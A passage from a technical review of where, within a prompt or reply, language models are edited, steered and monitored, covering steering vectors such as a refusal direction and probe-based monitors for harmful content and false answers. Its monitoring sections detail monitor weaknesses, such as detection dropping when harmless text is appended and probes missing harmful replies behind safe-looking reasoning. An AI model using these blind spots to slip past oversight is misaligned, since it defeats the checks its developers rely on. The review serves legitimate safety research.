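On the original questions, both newer methods nearly reproduce the whole text, but most of that improvement disappears on AKEW's paraphrases. The full-layer version of AnyEdit does best on AKEW's original questions but worse than the ordinary version on the paraphrases, which suggests it fits the original wording too closely.

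Splitting the text may also make facts in later chunks harder to retrieve. The key for the third chunk comes from a state that can reflect the first two, so a direct question about a detail in the third may not produce a similar key. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that edits made with long texts can come to depend on the text that preceded the fact. In one example, a fine-tuned model tended to add phrases such as "According to his birth certificate" before answering.

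AnyEdit can use fixed-length chunks, which may separate a calculation from its result. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) instead start chunks at the tokens that are most surprising given the model's predictions, and take each key from the token just before. They argue that the state just before a token influences it more than earlier states do, and that keys at these boundaries are less alike, which reduces interference between edits. They prove a limit on this interference that depends on how similar the keys are, much like the formula for how much of a ROME edit another key receives.

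On a collection of mathematics, code, science, news and poetry, the average overlap with the target text (BLEU, another score from 0 to 100) rose from 72.6 with AnyEdit to 75.0 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 42.3 to 50.1 in Llama-2-7B. *ManiEdit* (2026) also describes using the preceding chunk's last token as the key. *DynEdit* (2026) makes more edits where the model is uncertain about the next token, because those tokens are harder to edit and tend to carry more of the meaning.

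Careful placement may matter much less for methods that can change more weights. Tian and colleagues also tested FT-UKE, a fine-tuning method, which had BLEU scores of 99.9 in Llama-3.1 and 99.5 in Qwen2.5 with fixed-length chunks. Using surprising tokens as boundaries improved these scores by only about 0.05 points. BLEU measures how closely a model reproduces the target text, so a score near 100 doesn't show that the model can use the new facts to answer other questions.

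## Choosing the positions at which to steer a model

Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, to push it towards a behaviour such as politeness or refusal. Unlike editing, it doesn't change the model's weights. It requires choosing the token positions at which to extract the vector and those at which to add it. These can differ, and positions that work well for extracting the vector don't necessarily work well for adding it.

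### Extraction and application

A steering vector v is usually the difference between a model's average hidden states on two sets of prompts, taken at one position and layer. Researchers apply it by replacing the hidden state h with h + αv at one or more positions, where α is the steering factor. Arditi and colleagues made their refusal direction this way, extracting it at a post-instruction token in the chat template but adding it at every position. Their success shows that the template is a good place to find the direction, but it doesn't show whether the template is also the best place to add it.

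The way a steering vector is extracted may not affect its performance much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors extracted for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly. However, the paper compared prompts rather than token positions, and steering still had little effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

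### How a change at one token reaches the reply

Suppose a researcher adds αv to the last token of a prompt after layer 12. The change stays in that token's residual stream, so layer 13 and every later layer compute its key and value from an altered state. The model caches these keys and values and doesn't recompute them. The top-layer state at this position also changes, which can change the first token of the reply.

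At each later token, attention heads from layer 13 upwards can read the altered key and value, so the hidden states of the reply shift even though the researcher never changes them directly. A change to an earlier prompt token spreads in the same way, but it can affect the first token of the reply only through attention.

When a researcher steers every generated token, they add each vector to a state that already reflects the earlier additions. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that the changes can compound across layers and tokens until the text deteriorates. They instead add vectors once, directly to the stored keys and values of one prompt token. The model has already finished processing that token, so a change in one layer can't build on a change in the layer below.

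Cache steering meant to encourage step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2%. On maths problems, however, cache steering lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 67.2%.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out how strong a push at one token must be to match a weaker push at several. If each steered token gets a factor of λ, the matching factor β for a single token is

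β = λ × (attention weight on all the steered tokens) / (attention weight on the single token)

Suppose we steer five tokens with a factor of 1 each, and a head gives the last token an attention weight of 0.2 and the other four 0.1 each. The factors weighted by attention add up to 0.6, so steering only the last token with a factor of 3 has the same effect on that head's output. Steering only one of the other tokens would take a factor of 6. The match is exact only if steering doesn't change the attention weights.

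The words of the reply can also prolong the effect of steering. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse a dangerous request without further steering. The altered cache may have sustained the refusal, or the model may have continued refusing because a refusal is a likely continuation of "Sorry". Zhu and Zhu say their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

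*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, including one applied at the last layer, where no later attention layer can pass the change on to other positions. This vector acted mostly on the first generated token, making openings such as "To" or "Step" more likely. Adding the favoured word to the prompt without steering reproduced a substantial part of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary steering vector can also affect later positions through the cache. To separate this effect from that of the opening words, a researcher could keep the altered cache but force the model to begin with its original words.

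### How strongly each set of positions can be steered

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four common choices of where to add a steering vector. They always extracted the vector at the last prompt token, so only the positions where they added it varied. The models wrote replies of up to 32 tokens. For each choice, the upper limit on the steering factor was the smallest value at which most replies became corrupted, for example by turning into nonsense or heavy repetition.

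| Where the vector was added | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These limits measure how much steering the model tolerates, not how well the steering works. The model would tolerate any factor at a token with no influence on the reply, so the high limit at the last prompt token doesn't show that it's a good place to steer. The factors also apply to each token separately. In a 20-token prompt, a factor of 5 at every token adds up to 100, twice the 50 that Gemma tolerates at the last token alone.

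The limits are evidence against the idea that nearly all of the prompt's influence passes through its last token. Steering all prompt tokens includes steering the last one, so the two limits would be similar if the other tokens hardly mattered. But they differ by a factor of 10 in Gemma and 16 in LLaMA. By Zhu and Zhu's formula, a ratio of 10 would be consistent with the last token getting a tenth of the attention that goes to the prompt, although the formula doesn't predict when text breaks down.

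The limit was the same for steering all output tokens as for steering one prompt token, so the number of steered tokens can't fully explain the differences in limits. Both choices with low limits alter the entire prompt, leaving the model no unaltered version of the request. They also alter the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink. Steering every prompt token except the first would test whether altering the sink contributes to the low limits.

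### Steering the token before the question mark

The last token isn't always the best single place to steer. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that the correct answer appeared under some letters more often than others. They then took 200 questions where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had put the correct answer under A, and tried to move it to B. Before the model wrote the options, they added a steering vector at either the last token of the question or the one before it.

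Steering the penultimate token moved the answer to B in just over 22% of cases at the best layer, compared with 16–17% for the last token. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the last token is usually a question mark. Its hidden state may vary little in meaning between questions, which would make a vector extracted there less informative.

That explanation is about where to extract a vector, but they extracted and added each vector at the same position, so the results don't separate the effects of the two choices. Adding the penultimate token's vector at the question mark would separate them. The explanation also fits poorly with their probe results, since in most models the probes predicted the answer's letter best from the last token.

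The difference is only about ten questions, and it is between the best results over many layers. Random vectors of the same length moved 8–10% of answers to B, so part of the 22% probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the vector's direction. Steering also sometimes changed the question, in one case from the world's largest desert to the largest continent.

### How prompts steer models

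An instruction in the prompt also changes the hidden states of the reply. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, generated a reply with an instruction to show some trait, such as sycophancy, and then ran the model on the same reply without the instruction. The difference between the two hidden states at each token is the instruction's effect at that token.

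The push was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. In the sycophancy examples, it was consistently stronger at sentence markers and at branching points, where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector at every token, doesn't reproduce this pattern.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the hidden state at each token determine how strongly to steer there:

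h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The method trains w, b and v. In the main version, it trains them to make the steered states match those that the instruction produces. If w·h + b is 2 at a full stop and −1 at a token in the middle of a phrase, the method adds 2αv to the state at the full stop and nothing at the other token. It learns which tokens to steer, so nobody has to list the positions in advance.

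The table shows how strongly replies expressed three traits, on a scale from 0 to 100, with steering adjusted so that the replies were as coherent as those from prompting.

| Model | One layer, same push everywhere | One layer, push varies | All layers, same push everywhere | All layers, push varies | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
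| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Varying the push raised the score by 9 to 25 points when steering at one layer, but made little difference when steering at every layer. This may be partly because the model can correct a poorly distributed push. When Heyman and Vandeputte applied a constant push at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, its effect had started to resemble the uneven pattern from the prompt by layer 26.

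Choosing positions mattered more for instructions about format. Steering one layer of Phi-3-mini with a constant push produced the right format in 11.6% of replies, no better than the 11.9% without steering. The varying push raised this to 62.8%, still below the 72.5% from putting the instruction in the prompt. The constant push may have failed because a format rule matters only at certain points in a reply, such as where a section begins.

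*VERS* (2026) instead selects positions by a fixed rule. It steers a reasoning model only at paragraph boundaries in its reasoning, and in a 1.7-billion-parameter model it starts no earlier than the 256th generated token. The vector it adds has the same norm as the hidden state.

### Steering only the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a vector and its factor together, apply them to a few chosen prompt tokens, and do not steer the reply. Their main task is to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated request. They score each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, and give an overall score that also counts fluency and relevance. The table shows the best value of each score over a range of training settings.

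| Positions steered | Gemma2-9B, concept | Gemma2-9B, overall | Qwen2.5-32B, concept | Qwen2.5-32B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt introduced the concept most strongly but lowered the quality of the replies. Steering only the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall scores. But these prompts averaged only 17 tokens for Gemma2-9B and 13 for Qwen, so four tokens made up about a quarter to a third of the average prompt.

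Steering only the first four tokens in Qwen gave about the same overall score as steering every token. This is a problem for the idea that steering works best where information gathers, because the causal mask prevents those tokens from collecting information about the rest of the request. They are still useful places to add information because every later token can attend to them.

Bao and colleagues also tested how steering towards a concept affects unrelated abilities, using short versions of the MMLU exam and the GSM8K maths test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

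| Method | Gemma2-9B, MMLU | Gemma2-9B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 55.4 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector at every token | 54.2 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 6.6 |

Steering every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to solve maths problems, perhaps because it disturbed every step of the working. Steering only the prompt did much less damage to maths scores, but still lowered them by 19 to 25 percentage points. For Gemma on MMLU, it was hardly better than steering every token. An ordinary instruction did the least harm in every column of the table.

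In Gemma, some of this advantage may come from weaker steering. On the maths prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, the overall steering score was 0.49 when four tokens were steered and 0.64 when every token was. In Qwen, the four-token method did better on both counts, with an overall score of 1.04 against 0.75 for steering every token.

Zhu and Zhu found a similar trade-off using ordinary steering vectors, without training new ones. They applied the vectors only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the first four tokens of the reply. Across four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy on exam questions or maths problems. It even influenced how the models formatted a final answer after long reasoning. Full steering gave stronger control in some cases, but usually reduced accuracy more.

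Bao and colleagues, by contrast, report that vectors made for the full sequence don't transfer easily to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two differ. The disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. Zhu and Zhu steered mostly towards refusal, sentiment and politeness, which the opening words of a reply can largely determine, but those words may do less to keep an unrelated concept in the text. Testing both kinds of vector on the same tasks would help to show whether this explanation is right.

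### Steering random tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose positions at random, adding the steering vector at each token with probability p. They tested whether this could reduce toxic language and make text more fearful or sad in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B.

In LLaMA, steering half of the tokens, with the same factor at each steered token, kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. The emotions required steering more of the tokens, and steering 70% kept over 75% of the effect. The toxicity result may partly be because steering can't reduce toxicity much further once most of it is gone.

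Random steering also harmed the writing less. In Gemma, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model) rose as Eshraghi and colleagues steered more tokens. The best factor tended to be larger when they steered fewer tokens, which is consistent with Zhu and Zhu's formula.

At the same p, steering random tokens had a larger effect than steering a block of the first 32 or 64 tokens. For fear in LLaMA with p at 0.5, the gain was roughly twice that of the 32-token block. But the block method makes one random choice per text about whether to steer, so at 0.5 it leaves half of the texts unsteered. That alone could explain the doubling, so the result isn't good evidence that early tokens are a poor place to steer.

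### A few chosen tokens or a weak push everywhere

If a model's decision depends mostly on information at a few tokens, steering strongly at those tokens should be enough to change the decision. The single-token results support this for refusal, where the last prompt token directly determines how the reply begins. Heyman and Vandeputte's results also show that steering works better at some reply tokens than at others, at least when it is limited to one layer.

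The random method shows that careful selection isn't always necessary. Positions may still matter, because a random half of a long reply will include many of its sentence endings and branching points. Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test whether the same number of well-chosen tokens would do better. A fair comparison would also match the total push, since both the number of tokens and the factor affect the result.

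A weak push on every token can also be disruptive. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, steering all tokens had the lowest limit of the four choices, and in Bao and colleagues' tests it ruined the models' maths. Steering fewer tokens is therefore a reasonable starting point when a model also has to do other work. Steering only a few prompt tokens may not sustain a behaviour through a long reply, particularly in smaller models. Repeating the push at sentence or paragraph boundaries might sustain it while leaving most tokens unsteered.

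## Choosing the positions from which to monitor a model

A monitor checks a model's input and output for something its developer wants to catch, such as a harmful request or a false answer. Probes can do this with little extra compute because they read hidden states the model already computes. A probe scores one token at a time, but deciding whether to stop a reply requires a single score for the whole text, or for the text so far. A monitor can take that score from one position or combine scores from many.

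### Turning token scores into one score

Let h_t be the hidden state at token t of a text with T tokens. A linear probe gives that token the score z_t = w·h_t + b, where w and b come from training. These are common rules for the overall score s:

- Last token: s = z_T
- Mean: s = (z_1 + … + z_T)/T
- Maximum: s = the largest z_t
- Attention-weighted: s = Σ_t α_t z_t, with α_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ_j e^(q·h_j)
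- Sliding window: s = the largest z̄_t, with z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1))/M

The attention-weighted rule uses a second learned vector, q, to weight each token. Softmax pooling is a simpler version that uses z_t in place of q·h_t, so the highest scores get the most weight. The sliding window averages the M most recent scores at each point in the text.

Suppose a text has five tokens with scores of −2, −2, 6, −2 and −2, and the monitor raises an alarm when s is above zero.

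| Rule | Overall score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | no |
| Mean | −0.4 | no |
| Maximum | 6 | yes |
| Attention-weighted, with weight 0.6 on the third token and 0.1 on each of the others | 2.8 | yes |
| Sliding window of two tokens | 2 | yes |

The first two rules miss the harm if the third token is the only harmful detail in the text, and the other three raise a false alarm if that token is the name of a virus in a student's biology question. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) finds that such false alarms are common in probes for chemical and biological weapons, because legitimate experts use the same terms.

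Longer texts make both problems worse. Another 95 tokens that each score −2 would lower the mean to −1.92 and leave the maximum at 6. But with more tokens, it is also more likely that a harmless one will push the maximum over the threshold. If every harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing it, a harmless text of 300 tokens would trigger a false alarm 26% of the time, and one of 3,000 tokens 95% of the time.

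To reduce false alarms, He and colleagues average the K highest windows instead of taking the single highest one:

s = (1/K) × (sum of the K largest z̄_t)

They use windows of 16 tokens and a K of 8, so that no single window can decide the result. However, neighbouring windows overlap, so one token with a very high score can raise the scores of 16 windows at once, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from several places. They also add a training penalty for harmless conversations in which the window scores vary widely, which discourages isolated spikes more directly.

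### Truthfulness at the exact answer

Some positions carry a much clearer signal than others. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers in four models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models answered freely, so a reply might begin "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct, which in this example means "Hartford".

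The table shows AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Where the probe reads | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
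| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer was the best position in every column, although its lead on trivia with Llama 3 was only 0.02. The state at the end of the question can't reflect which answer the model went on to give, but probes there still did better than chance, probably because it reflects how likely the model is to get that question right. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer and rose again towards the end of the reply.

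A monitor that probes the exact answer tokens must first locate them. Orgad and colleagues used a language model for this, which adds computation, and the method only suits replies that contain a short, identifiable answer. Their probes also transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills, so choosing the right token is not enough to produce a general lie detector.

### Two pathways to the truthfulness signal

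A probe at the answer might detect whether the answer fits the question, or it might rely on features of the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, distinguished these cases in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded a probe's prediction for each answer, then blocked attention from later positions to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", at every layer up to the one the probe reads. They classed the case as question-anchored if the prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it didn't.

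Sorting cases by whether the verdict flips guarantees some difference between the groups, so two further tests are more informative. In the first, Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with one from another question, and verdicts flipped much more often in the question-anchored group. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. This changed the probe's output substantially for question-anchored cases but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

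The question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known subjects, and the models answered them more accurately than the answer-anchored cases, which more often involved obscure subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't.

This distinction can improve a monitor. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each group and a third to estimate which group a case belonged to. In Llama-3-8B, combining them raised the AUROC range across four datasets from 0.70–0.89 to 0.75–0.92. A second method, which adjusts how strongly the answer attends to the question before the probe reads it, reached 0.79–0.94. Both methods still read from the answer, but some of the information they read there comes from the question, so a monitor given a quoted answer without its question would lose that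 information.

### Inserting a token to read from

The best position for a monitor may be a token inserted specifically for monitoring. The assistant header (a chat template's post-instruction tokens) normally appears only before the reply, but in *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) insert it again partway through. They pause the reply, add the header to a temporary copy of the context, and read the hidden state at one of the header's tokens with a probe. They then discard the copy, and the original reply continues unless the probe detects harmful content.

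Probes were trained on conversations sampled every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into the reply. Probes on an inserted header classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly in models from several families, including gpt-oss-120b. Probes on the last generated token did worse at every layer. Inserting a line break helped far less than inserting part of the header, so adding a position isn't enough by itself.

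This is probably because the decision to refuse normally depends on these header tokens, while a generated token mainly helps predict the next word of the current sentence. In one harmful example, features linked to refusal were barely active throughout the reply but became active at the inserted header.

The probe does more than predict refusal. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful text, the probe still flagged about 90% of harmful replies. It also worked nearly perfectly in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given the header.

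The 99.5% figure may be somewhat inflated. All the harmful training examples came from one fine-tuned GPT model, while the harmless ones came from other collections, so the probe could have learned differences in style. That GPT model also wrote the harmful replies in one of the main tests, in which the probe flagged 99.7 to 100% of replies after 500 tokens. Tests in which the monitored model wrote the harmful text itself are better evidence. In those tests, the probe cut the average success rate of adversarial prompts against Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

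Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the conversation is, because the model reuses its cached keys and values. A separate guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to process a 10,000-token reply.

### The last token of a request

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares three ways of reading a prompt to detect harmful requests. The detector finds a direction for harmfulness at each layer, measures how closely a hidden state aligns with it, and classifies the prompt by how that alignment changes across layers. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks. The bottom row is a control that replaces the learned directions with random ones.

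| What the detector reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Mean over all tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The first-token scores look surprisingly high, because a causal model's state at the first token can't reflect the rest of the request. Mohammad and Bayazıt don't specify which token they mean. If it is a BOS token or the first token of a fixed chat template, the detector must classify every prompt the same way. If it is the first word of the request, the detector can distinguish requests only by that word, such as "How" or "Write".

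To judge a score of 80.6, we need to know what a detector would score if it gave every prompt the same answer. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe their measure as macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of zero for harmless prompts, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 50.

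But one of the eight benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only harmful requests, and the Llama detector's score of 98.4 on it appears to be ordinary F1 for the harmful class. A detector that flagged every prompt would then score 100 on SimpleSafetyTests and 66.7 on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A constant guess could come much closer to 80.6 than the name of the measure suggests, so the first-token scores aren't good evidence that the first position holds information about the request.

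The last token's lead of 2.1 to 2.6 points over the mean is easier to interpret, but the comparison may have favored the last token. The method learns its directions from last-token states, and if Mohammad and Bayazıt used the same directions for the mean, those directions would suit the mean less well.

The harmful part of a request also doesn't always come at the end. Mohammad and Bayazıt added harmless text to the end of harmful prompts. With Llama, the last-token score fell from 86.3 to 85.0 after 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 after 200. The decline is gradual because the last token can still attend to the earlier harmful text. But the 4.8-point drop after 200 tokens is about half of the detector's lead over random directions.

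A variant called max-pooling held up better, dropping from 85.9 to 83.8. However, it takes the maximum over layers rather than tokens and still reads only the last position, so the test doesn't show whether pooling over tokens would help.

### Last-token and pooled readings compared

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did compare pooling over tokens. They used probes for the truth of an answer and for the sentiment of a review, with these AUROC scores:

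| Model | Truth, last token | Truth, maximum | Truth, mean | Sentiment, last token | Sentiment, maximum | Sentiment, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

The last token beat the maximum in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. The mean was slightly worse than the last token for truth and slightly better for sentiment, though the gains for sentiment weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because it is spread over the whole review.

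For reasoning models, however, one study found that using only the last token worked worse than taking the mean or maximum across tokens. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used probes on a request and the model's written reasoning to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. Across seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, average AUROC was 72.0% for the last token, 91.3% for the mean and 92.5% for the maximum.

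Last-token readings were also unstable. The estimated probability of harm changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so an alarm could switch on and off within a few words. Pooled readings were much steadier, but partly because one new token hardly changes the mean of a thousand, whether or not that mean is accurate. The AUROC scores are therefore stronger evidence for pooling than its steadiness is.

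### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers trained each probe. Sadeghi and Becker trained one direction on last-token states, then applied it to every token and took the maximum score. States in the middle of a text have different averages and vary in different ways, so a direction that works at the end can give some of them misleadingly high scores, which the maximum then selects. For the mean, they trained a new direction on averaged states, and most of the gap disappeared. They acknowledge that the maximum might work better with a probe trained on every token.

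Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their pooled probes with the pooling in place. Their last-token probes often had the opposite problem, because the last token of the training text played a different role from the last token of the reasoning. They used four kinds of training text, and these are the average AUROC scores over the seven models for each:

| Training text | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
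|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only, inside a question about whether they are harmful | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Whole examples inside the same kind of question | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Whole examples in the chat template | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| The model's own reasoning | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

As the training text came to resemble the test text, the gap between the last token and the maximum shrank from about 35 points to about 10. Pooling depends less on having the right final token, so it is less affected when the training text doesn't match the test text.

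Text length is a likely explanation for the remaining 10 points. Sadeghi and Becker used short answers and the first 120 words of reviews, so the last token was never far from the relevant part. A reasoning trace can be much longer and move between topics, so its last token may mostly reflect the current step.

He and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their method scored 1.6 to 7.9 points higher than an earlier sliding-window probe on conversations about chemical weapons, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. The gain was only 0.3 to 1.1 points on a more general set of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens. Both comparisons use a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. But the general set also had vaguer definitions of what to flag, and He and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why the gain was smaller.

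The studies differ in other ways too. Sadeghi and Becker score each token and take the highest score. Chrabąszcz and colleagues transform each hidden state with a small network, take the maximum of each coordinate across tokens, and compute a score from the result, so their score can draw on several tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also predict a reply that the model hasn't written yet, whereas Sadeghi and Becker classify existing text. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could cut the same reasoning traces to different lengths and train a separate probe for each reading rule at each length.

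### What a single position misses

A monitor at the end of the prompt can stop a reply before it begins, but it misses anything that becomes clear only later. Latent Guard has this limit because it reads the end of the user's instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just after the prompt and became easier to separate at inserted headers as the reply went on. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector scored 84.7 on the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B and 83.4 on a reasoning version. But it reads only the prompt, and they acknowledge that it would miss a harmful conclusion that emerges during the reasoning.

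The right time to check also depends on what the monitor is meant to predict. Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted maths errors nearly as well from the first 5% of the reasoning as from all of it, but their predictions of harmful replies kept improving as they used more of the reasoning.

Reading every position also misses some harmful replies. The written reasoning and the final reply differed in whether they were harmful in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. When the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful, a pooled probe caught only about 40% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

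A monitor that reads only the latest token can miss a brief signal earlier in the reply. If it reads only the tokens of the exact answer, it can miss a false statement elsewhere, such as a wrong date in a sentence that names the right city.

Repeated checks cover more of the reply, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. A check every 25 tokens means 100 checks in a 2,500-token reply. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, almost 10% of harmless replies that long would trigger at least one. Zhang and colleagues counted a harmless reply as a false alarm if any of their checks flagged it. With Gemma-2-9B, the false alarm rate was at most 1.8% on seven ordinary benchmarks and 0.4% on a set of safe requests that contain alarming words. Many of those benchmarks call for fairly short answers, so a developer would need to measure the rate again on replies as long as those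 the model will write.

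## Whether the same positions matter when the wording changes

People can ask for the same fact in many ways, but most experiments on factual recall use prompts built from a few templates. Whether their results carry over to other wordings depends on whether the token in the same role, such as the last token of a name, stays important, whether the hidden state at that position stays similar, and whether an edit or probe made there with one wording works with another.

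Rewording a prompt can change the hidden state at a position without changing the position's role. The last token of a request can always draw on the whole request, but a detector that read its hidden state became less accurate when Mohammad and Bayazıt added harmless text to the end of harmful prompts. Even if the hidden state stays the same, an edit to it may not work, because later layers may use it differently when the rest of the prompt changes.

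### Text before and after a name

In a model with a causal mask, the state at a name's last token depends only on that token and the text before it. Paraphrasing the Space Needle prompt should therefore change the state at "Needle" only if it changes the text before that token.

| Wording | State at "Needle" |
|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in downtown | the original |
| The Space Needle stands in the city of | identical to the original |
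| We landed on Friday. The Space Needle is in | changed by an unrelated sentence |
| The city that is home to the Space Needle is | changed, and can reflect the relation |

In the last wording, the model can use the words that specify the requested fact when it processes the name. It could then add the city to its representation of the name and leave out other facts, which isn't possible when the name comes first. If the prompt ends with the name, the last subject token is also the position that predicts the answer, so a large effect there could come from either role.

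A paraphrase that moves the subject can change the key that triggers an edit, so it is a harder test of the edit than a paraphrase that changes only the words after the subject. If the words before the subject stay the same, the key does too, and any failure must come from the new value or from how later layers use it.

### Names with a different decisive token

Even with ordinary wording, the last token of a name isn't always the important one. The averages in Meng and colleagues' causal-tracing experiments include some exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Microsoft developed NTFS, the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, they are at "Windows", and the rest of the name matters much less. The decisive token is also the first one when the model recalls where Madame de Montesson died ("Madame") and where Mitsubishi Electric is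 headquartered ("Mitsubishi").

The model may not need these names in full, because "Windows" points to Microsoft whatever product name follows, and "Madame" suggests France. In another prompt, no group of MLP outputs within the name had a decisive effect, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" to predict that a person played the piano.

Individual prompts also vary considerably. Restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs at the best place for each prompt raised the correct answer's average probability from 8.5% with noise to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. The best single choice for all prompts, centred on layer 17 at the last subject token, raised it to only 15.0%. Some of this gap comes from luck and from variation in the best layer, as with single hidden states.

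Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, go further and argue that the division of labour between early MLPs and later attention is not stable. They couldn't distinguish the two sites when they traced grammatical patterns such as subject-verb agreement. They report that many traces of factual prompts also lack the division, as do averaged traces.

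This conflicts with the standard account, but the last subject token may still be important. Choe and colleagues found early effects at that token in all four model families they compared, even though the balance between attention and MLPs varied. The token's role therefore seems more consistent across families than the roles of attention and MLPs at that position.

### Recalled facts and guesses

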